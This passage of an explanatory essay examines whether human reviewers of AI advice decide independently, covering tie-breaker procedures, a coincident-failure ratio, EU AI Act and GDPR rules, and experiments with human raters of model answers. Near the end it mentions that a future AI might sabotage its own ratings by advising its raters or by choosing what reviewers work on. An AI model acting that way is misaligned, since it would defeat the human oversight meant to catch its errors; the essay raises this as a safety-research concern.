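Berger and colleagues tested the procedure on ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, covering tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. It was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by 4.45 points overall. Against advice with explanations, it did better in 11 of 16 comparisons and worse in three. All three losses were in detecting fake hotel reviews, where unaided people were right only 51 percent of the time and made poor tie-breakers.

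Berger and colleagues simulated this procedure by combining answers that people had already given alone, so their tie-breakers did not know there was a tie. In a real office, someone who sees only disputed files will know that each one is disputed, and might take more care or lose confidence. The office must also withhold the two earlier answers from the tie-breaker, who would otherwise become an exposed reviewer. And it has to pay for the extra work, which was needed in 22 to 49 percent of cases in the datasets.

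The procedure is useful for proving independence because at least one person reached each final answer without seeing the AI's. That is the first person if they and the AI agree, and the second person if they don't. The organization can support the no-exposure claim with access logs and doesn't have to estimate anyone's Y(0).

The AI can still affect the outcome, because its answer determines which cases get a second look, and the tie-breaker can overrule the first person. In the worked example, the final answer differs from the first person's in 21 percent of cases. Without the AI, the first person's answer would have stood. So an affected person can truthfully be told that a human reached the decision independently, but not that it would have been the same without the AI.

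### Sharing errors without sharing answers

The calculation of 82.6 percent assumed that the tie-breaker is right 70 percent of the time whether the AI is right or wrong. In the datasets, tie-breakers agreed with the AI in 71 percent of disputes where it was right, but rejected its answer in only 47 percent of disputes where it was wrong. They gave the AI's wrong answer slightly more than half the time, even though they had never seen it.

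Putting these rates into the example lowers the accuracy from 82.6 to 79.6 percent, just below that of the AI working alone. Accuracy is lower still when people see the advice. Berger and colleagues found that people who had disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 34 percent of the time when it was right and kept their own 80 percent of the time when it was wrong, which gives about 75.4 percent in the example. These people had already reached the right answer before they saw the wrong one, whereas the tie-breakers had no earlier answer, so the 80 percent doesn't mean that exposure makes people better at catching errors.

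Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes a way to measure shared errors, the coincident-failure ratio. The article concerns AI systems that write and check software, but Ghanem extends the argument to human reviewers. Applied to AI review, the ratio is

ρ = (share of all cases where the AI errs and the reviewer misses it) / (AI's error rate × reviewer's miss rate on errors from other sources)

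The denominator is the value expected if the reviewer's errors were independent of the AI's. A ratio of 1 means the reviewer catches the AI's errors as often as anyone else's. A ratio above 1 means the reviewer and the AI tend to fail on the same cases, and a ratio below 1 means the reviewer is especially good at catching this AI's mistakes.

Suppose an AI misjudges 100 of 1,000 files. To test the reviewer, the organization plants errors that did not come from the AI, and the reviewer misses 20 percent of them. If the organization assumes that the reviewer's errors are independent of the AI's, it will expect about 20 of the AI's 100 mistakes to get through. If 50 get through, the ratio of actual to expected misses is 0.05 / (0.10 × 0.20) = 2.5, so the reviewer misses the AI's errors two and a half times as often as the planted ones.

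A high ratio of actual shared errors to the number expected under independence can come from reading the AI's answer first, but it can also arise without any exposure because some cases are hard for everyone. For example, a person and an AI might each err on 10 percent of 500 easy files and 50 percent of 500 hard ones, with their errors unrelated within each group. Each is wrong on 30 percent of all the files, so if their errors were independent overall, both would be wrong on 9 percent. But both are wrong on 1 percent of the easy files and 25 percent of the hard ones, which averages 13 percent. The ratio is 0.13 / 0.09, or about 1.4, although neither has seen the other's work.

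Blurred scans and missing pages would have this effect, as would a detail that misleads people and also misled those who labeled the AI's training data. Ghanem cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers independently wrote 27 versions of the same software, and the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. Using a second AI as the unexposed reviewer may not help much. In another study Ghanem cites, nine models from several companies made broadly the same coding errors.

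A judgment can therefore be independent of the AI's advice without being independent evidence that the advice is right. In the example with easy and hard files, when the person and the AI agree, they are right about 80 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent if their errors were unrelated. A forensic examiner could truthfully testify that she never saw the machine's match, but the jury would still be wrong to treat the two opinions as fully separate confirmations.

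An organization can use the ratio to help detect influence by randomly assigning some reviewers to see the advice first and others to record their own judgment first, then comparing the two groups' ratios. Hard files would raise both ratios equally, so a higher ratio among those who saw the advice first would point to exposure as the cause. Ghanem predicts this result but has not tested it. The measurement also requires cases with known right answers, which are easier to find for software bugs than for bail decisions. The organization would have to repeat it each time the AI changes.

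### Showing a disputed file to other people

Unexposed reviewers can also provide evidence about a past decision. Suppose a defendant disputes Laura's "match", the laboratory gives the same file to ten other analysts without the AI's output, and nine of them say "match". This is the withholding trial run on one file instead of a thousand, and it avoids the problem of choosing which cases to count.

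Ten people are still a small sample, so if nine of them say "match", the share of all such analysts who would say it could plausibly be as low as 56 percent. If all ten say it, the lower limit is about 69 percent. Either figure is enough for a preponderance of the evidence if Laura is a typical analyst, but she may not be. If she has a record of unaided decisions, the laboratory could check whether she tends to say "match" more or less readily than her colleagues. The ten analysts would also need a file that the AI had not assembled.

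The analysts may share the AI's errors, and all nine may be wrong. That would be a serious problem for a court trying to identify the suspect, but it doesn't weaken the same-decision claim, which is only about what Laura would have said. If a photograph misled nine analysts out of ten, it would probably have misled her too.

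## What human review can guarantee

An organization that gave a disputed file to ten analysts who hadn't seen the AI's advice would be doing far more than European law requires. The EU's main rule on overseeing AI is meant to ensure that a person can reject a system's recommendation, but it doesn't require proof that the person decided independently.

### What the EU rules require

The EU's AI Act has detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists examples such as software that sorts CVs for recruiters and credit scoring that can cost someone a loan. The rule on human oversight is in the European Commission's *Article 14*. Companies that develop high-risk systems, which the Act calls providers, must design them so that the people overseeing them can:

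- understand what the system can and cannot do, and interpret its output correctly
- "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation
- stop the system safely

Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to cover hiring and lending systems from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July to postpone this, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the article will apply from December 2, 2027, to uses such as hiring and lending, and from August 2, 2028, to AI built into regulated products. Only one of the standards, on quality management, had been published by October.

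Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, worry that providers will treat the awareness requirement as a duty to print a warning. They argue that a warning alone would not be enough, because Article 14 also requires effective oversight, and a provider can't know whether a warning works without checking. Their concern seems reasonable, since warnings did not reduce the shift in people's opinions in the experiments with biased writing assistants.

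Even on this stricter reading, enforcement would be difficult. Laux and Ruschemeier note that a single decision rarely reveals automation bias and that re-running the review as an experiment would usually cost too much. They expect courts to rely on experts who examine the working conditions and the timestamps. An expert could show that a reviewer approved each file in ten seconds, which is good evidence of a poor review but doesn't show what the reviewer would have decided without the advice.

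Two other provisions of the Act come closer to requiring independence. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. "Separately" seems to mean separately from each other, since both people have already seen the AI's identification when they check it. The law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities if it would be disproportionate.

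The other provision is an exception to the high-risk rules for certain systems that examine completed human assessments. It can apply if the system is "not meant to replace or influence" the assessment without proper human review. The provider decides whether its own system qualifies, but it must document its reasoning, which national authorities can ask to see. Laux and Ruschemeier say it is unclear how anyone would prove that the AI had not influenced the human decision. A judgment locked before the AI's output appeared would be good evidence, but the exception doesn't specifically require one.

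Since 2018, Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has given people a right not to be subject to significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023, in a case about credit scores from the German agency SCHUFA, that a human signature does not by itself take a decision outside this rule. As Laux and Ruschemeier read the ruling, a loan decision counts as automated if it rests decisively on the score, even if a bank employee had real power to decide otherwise.

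This test is much closer to the same-decision claim. A loan officer who wrote "refuse" before seeing the score has good evidence that the score was not decisive, while an officer who can only point to an override button does not. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a decision can comply with the AI Act's oversight rules and still be an automated decision under Article 22. But they say it is unclear how much human involvement Article 22 requires, and almost impossible to prove from outside that a human really made a decision.

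### An experiment with hiring and lending

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and other European Commission researchers, reports an experiment in which professionals could reject an AI's recommendation and knew that it might discriminate. The researchers first asked 528 members of the public to do timed sums and to decide how much of a loan to pay back. They used the results to train AI systems to predict who would be a good employee or borrower.

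The researchers then asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make 12 choices, each between two applicants. About a third decided alone. Another third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favored men. Participants could see these preferences, and the researchers told those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

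The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent the generic AI's discrimination. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. Before the task, Germans tended to say they preferred German applicants, and Italians tended to say they preferred Italians. Participants overrode the fair AI's recommendations to suit such preferences. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

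Automation bias may not fully explain the result. Participants earned more if an applicant they chose performed well, and the generic AI predicted performance better than the fair one on the data used to build it. Some may have noticed the discrimination and followed the advice anyway for the money. In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. Reviewers who recognize a bias may therefore still go along with it when they have a reason to.

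The experiment also gives a reason not to treat independence as a goal in itself. A German banker who rejected the fair AI's choice and picked another German instead decided more independently but also discriminated more. An auditor who counted overrides as a sign of good oversight would have given that banker credit for the decision.

### People who check a model's answers

AI developers also depend on human review. In a common training method, people rate a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce answers that people would rate highly. As answers have become harder to check, developers have started giving raters an AI assistant, so the raters are exposed to AI advice.

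In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested what an AI assistant should show human raters. The raters judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. Across 1,918 sentences, individual raters working alone were right 75.1 percent of the time and an AI fact-checker 87.7 percent. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, its accuracy fell to 60.5 percent, and people did better. The researchers then showed separate groups of raters different parts of the AI's output and compared their accuracy on these 280 sentences.

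| What the raters saw | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI output | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly lower than with no AI output |

Showing raters only the evidence helped them when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Adding the reasoning and the verdict helped more when the AI was right, but led raters to rely on the AI too much when it was wrong. Showing the verdict with a confidence score also caused overreliance. The verdict alone lowered raters' accuracy when the AI was wrong, but not by a statistically significant amount.

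The best arrangement accepted the AI's answer when the AI was confident and otherwise used a majority vote of raters who had seen the AI's evidence. It was right 91.3 percent of the time, compared with 89.3 percent when the raters had no assistance and 87.7 percent for the AI alone.

Raters who see only evidence are in much the same position as Sergio, the analyst whose system gave him tools but no recommendation. They can't claim they had no exposure to the AI, because it chose which sources to quote. But they have to reach a verdict without a recommendation to follow, so it is more plausible that the verdict is their own.

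In a later round, after the pool of raters had gained practice, seeing the evidence no longer helped significantly. Unaided raters were now right on 82.7 percent of all the sentences. Showing raters everything, including the verdict and confidence score, made them less accurate than unaided raters on the difficult sentences. A developer would therefore have to repeat the comparison as its raters improve.

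*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on a wider range of tasks, found much smaller gains. It combined lay people's answers with those of OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on questions about science, long texts, facts and deception. The AI was right on 68.9 percent of the test questions, a majority vote of unaided people on 49.9 percent, and the best combination on 69.3 percent. The study was too small to tell whether the 0.4-point gain over the AI alone was real.

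Unaided people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9 percent of questions, and the AI's confidence was a poor guide to which ones. The AI was wrong on about 31 percent of questions, so people correctly answered fewer than a third of those it missed. Experts would probably have answered more of them correctly.

Xu and colleagues showed people the AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, when its confidence was low. This raised accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right, but the 5.3-point gain where it was wrong was not statistically significant. People tended to favor the first suggestion even when the second was correct.

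Giving reviewers more time doesn't necessarily help. In one of the two experiments in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 106 freelancers answered questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer, knew it was usually but not always right, and spent about 20 minutes researching online. Those who had only the AI's answer and their own research got 74 percent right, while the AI alone got 75 percent. The research made participants more confident in the AI's answers, even the wrong ones.

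The study used older models and asked questions outside the participants' expertise, but its result still limits what an activity log can prove. A log with 20 minutes of research shows that the reviewer didn't just click "approve" without looking, but not whether they were testing the AI's answer or looking for support for it.

### How a model's errors return as approval

Overreliance does more damage when a developer trains a model on the ratings. Jain and colleagues warn that unreliable feedback can reward answers that look good but aren't. If the raters have seen an AI's verdict, some of the approval recorded as human judgment is the AI's opinion.

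In a hypothetical example, a model writes 1,000 answers, of which 200 are wrong. An AI checker built from a similar model marks 120 of the wrong answers correct. Raters working alone would miss 48 of those 120 errors (40 percent), while raters who see the checker's verdicts would miss 72 (60 percent). Raters therefore approve 24 more wrong answers because of the verdicts, and training on those answers teaches the model to repeat the mistakes.

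If the developer tests the checker against the same ratings, the checker will also look better without having improved, because 24 more of its wrong verdicts will count as correct.

Adding raters can make this worse. Suppose three people rate each answer, the majority wins, and their errors are unrelated except for the effect of the verdict. Raters who haven't seen the verdict miss 40 percent of the 120 errors individually and about 35 percent by majority vote. Raters who have seen it miss 60 percent individually and about 65 percent by majority vote. Voting reduces errors only when each rater is more likely to be right than wrong.

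The next version of the checker might then learn from these ratings and become more confident in the same mistakes. If the developer sends only low-confidence answers to people, those mistakes could stop reaching human reviewers. A practical safeguard is to keep a separate set of ratings, from people who have seen no AI output, for testing only.

### Whether independence is worth its cost

Reviewers who work without AI advice can make much worse decisions than those who see it. In the other experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people answered two-choice questions on similar subjects. They were right 55 percent of the time alone, little better than guessing, and 71 percent of the time after talking to an AI. They would have done better still by always accepting the AI's answers, which were right 75 percent of the time.

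The experiment may be typical of cases where the AI knows more than the reviewer. Recchia and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. The combination usually beat both only where people alone were better than the AI.

An independent second opinion can be useful even if it is less accurate than the first. Suppose again that an AI is right 80 percent of the time on two-choice questions and a reviewer working alone is right 70 percent of the time. If their errors are unrelated, they agree in 62 percent of cases, and when they agree they are right about 90 percent of the time. Someone can re-examine the other 38 percent, where they disagree. If the reviewer copies the AI, they always agree and are right 80 percent of the time, so their agreement adds no information.

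However, this benefit depends on the reviewer making different mistakes from the AI. Suppose the reviewer is still right 70 percent of the time overall but catches only 30 percent of the AI's errors, close to the share in Xu and colleagues' study. When the two agree, they are right only 82 percent of the time, barely better than the AI alone. Before paying for an independent review, an organization should measure how often its reviewers make the same errors as the AI, for example with the coincident-failure ratio.

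Safety researchers have another reason to want separate human judgment. Jain and colleagues point out that a future AI might try to sabotage how it is rated. It could do so easily if it also advised its raters. People could be useful here even if they are less accurate on most tasks. Xu and colleagues included three tests of detecting deception, and people did slightly better than the AI on one of them, getting 83.3 percent right compared with 81.7 percent. On all three, the AI's confidence was not a useful sign of when it was wrong.

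In another part of the study, the AI divided each question into smaller ones and sent people those it was unsure about. This failed on the deception tests because the smaller questions were about the content of a conversation, such as gardening advice, and not about whether the AI in it was behaving suspiciously. An assistant can therefore undermine a review by choosing what the reviewer works on, even if it doesn't recommend an answer.

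Legislators face the same tradeoff between independence and accuracy. Laux and Ruschemeier note that the AI Act mentions the tendency to trust AI too much but not the tendency to trust it too little. They suggest this may reflect a choice to accept some human errors in order to protect human autonomy. But those errors can harm people other than the reviewer, such as a job applicant whom a recruiter wrongly rejects against the AI's advice.

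Much of the disagreement comes from treating different tasks as if they were the same. A patient with a suspected tumor wants the right diagnosis and gains nothing if the doctor ignores a good AI reading. In the American diagnosis trial, physicians scored higher with the AI's help, whether they saw its advice before or after giving their own answers. The hospital should choose the arrangement that gives the best decision and say that the doctor and the AI made it jointly.

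Other tasks depend on the reviewer's opinion being separate from the AI's, as when a forensic examiner confirms a machine's match for a court, a person writes the answer key for testing a model, or an auditor checks whether a hiring system discriminates. If anyone will count the reviewer's agreement as extra evidence that the AI was right, the reviewer should reach a judgment before seeing the AI's answer, even if that makes the judgment less accurate.

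Bail, hiring and lending are harder to classify because the people affected may want both an accurate decision and a person who has thought about their case. A bank can offer both through record-first review, in which the loan officer records a decision before seeing the AI's score. If the officer changes that decision after seeing the score, the bank can truthfully say that a person considered the application, but not that the score made no difference.

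### Four ways to arrange a review

An organization can combine these arrangements, for example by showing advice in most cases and withholding it in a random sample. How long a second review takes depends mostly on the length of the file. Jain and colleagues' raters averaged 13 to 25 ratings an hour, depending on the round. At that rate, a second opinion on 1,000 sentences would take roughly 40 to 77 hours.

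| Arrangement | Claim it can support | Main gap | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice shown throughout | A person was able to reject the advice | Nobody knows what the reviewer would have decided without it | No extra review time, but a risk of overreliance |
| Record-first review | Same decision, if the first and final answers match | The reviewer may have seen AI advice elsewhere or made little effort the first time | About a minute and a half per case in the diagnosis trial, and possibly some accuracy |
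| Unexposed second reviewer | No exposure, for the second reviewer's judgment | The second reviewer may share the AI's errors, and their answer doesn't prove what the first would have decided | A second full review of each case |
| Random withholding | How often advice changes decisions, within limits | It can't show whether the advice changed one particular decision | Some cases go without useful advice, and small effects take thousands of cases to measure |
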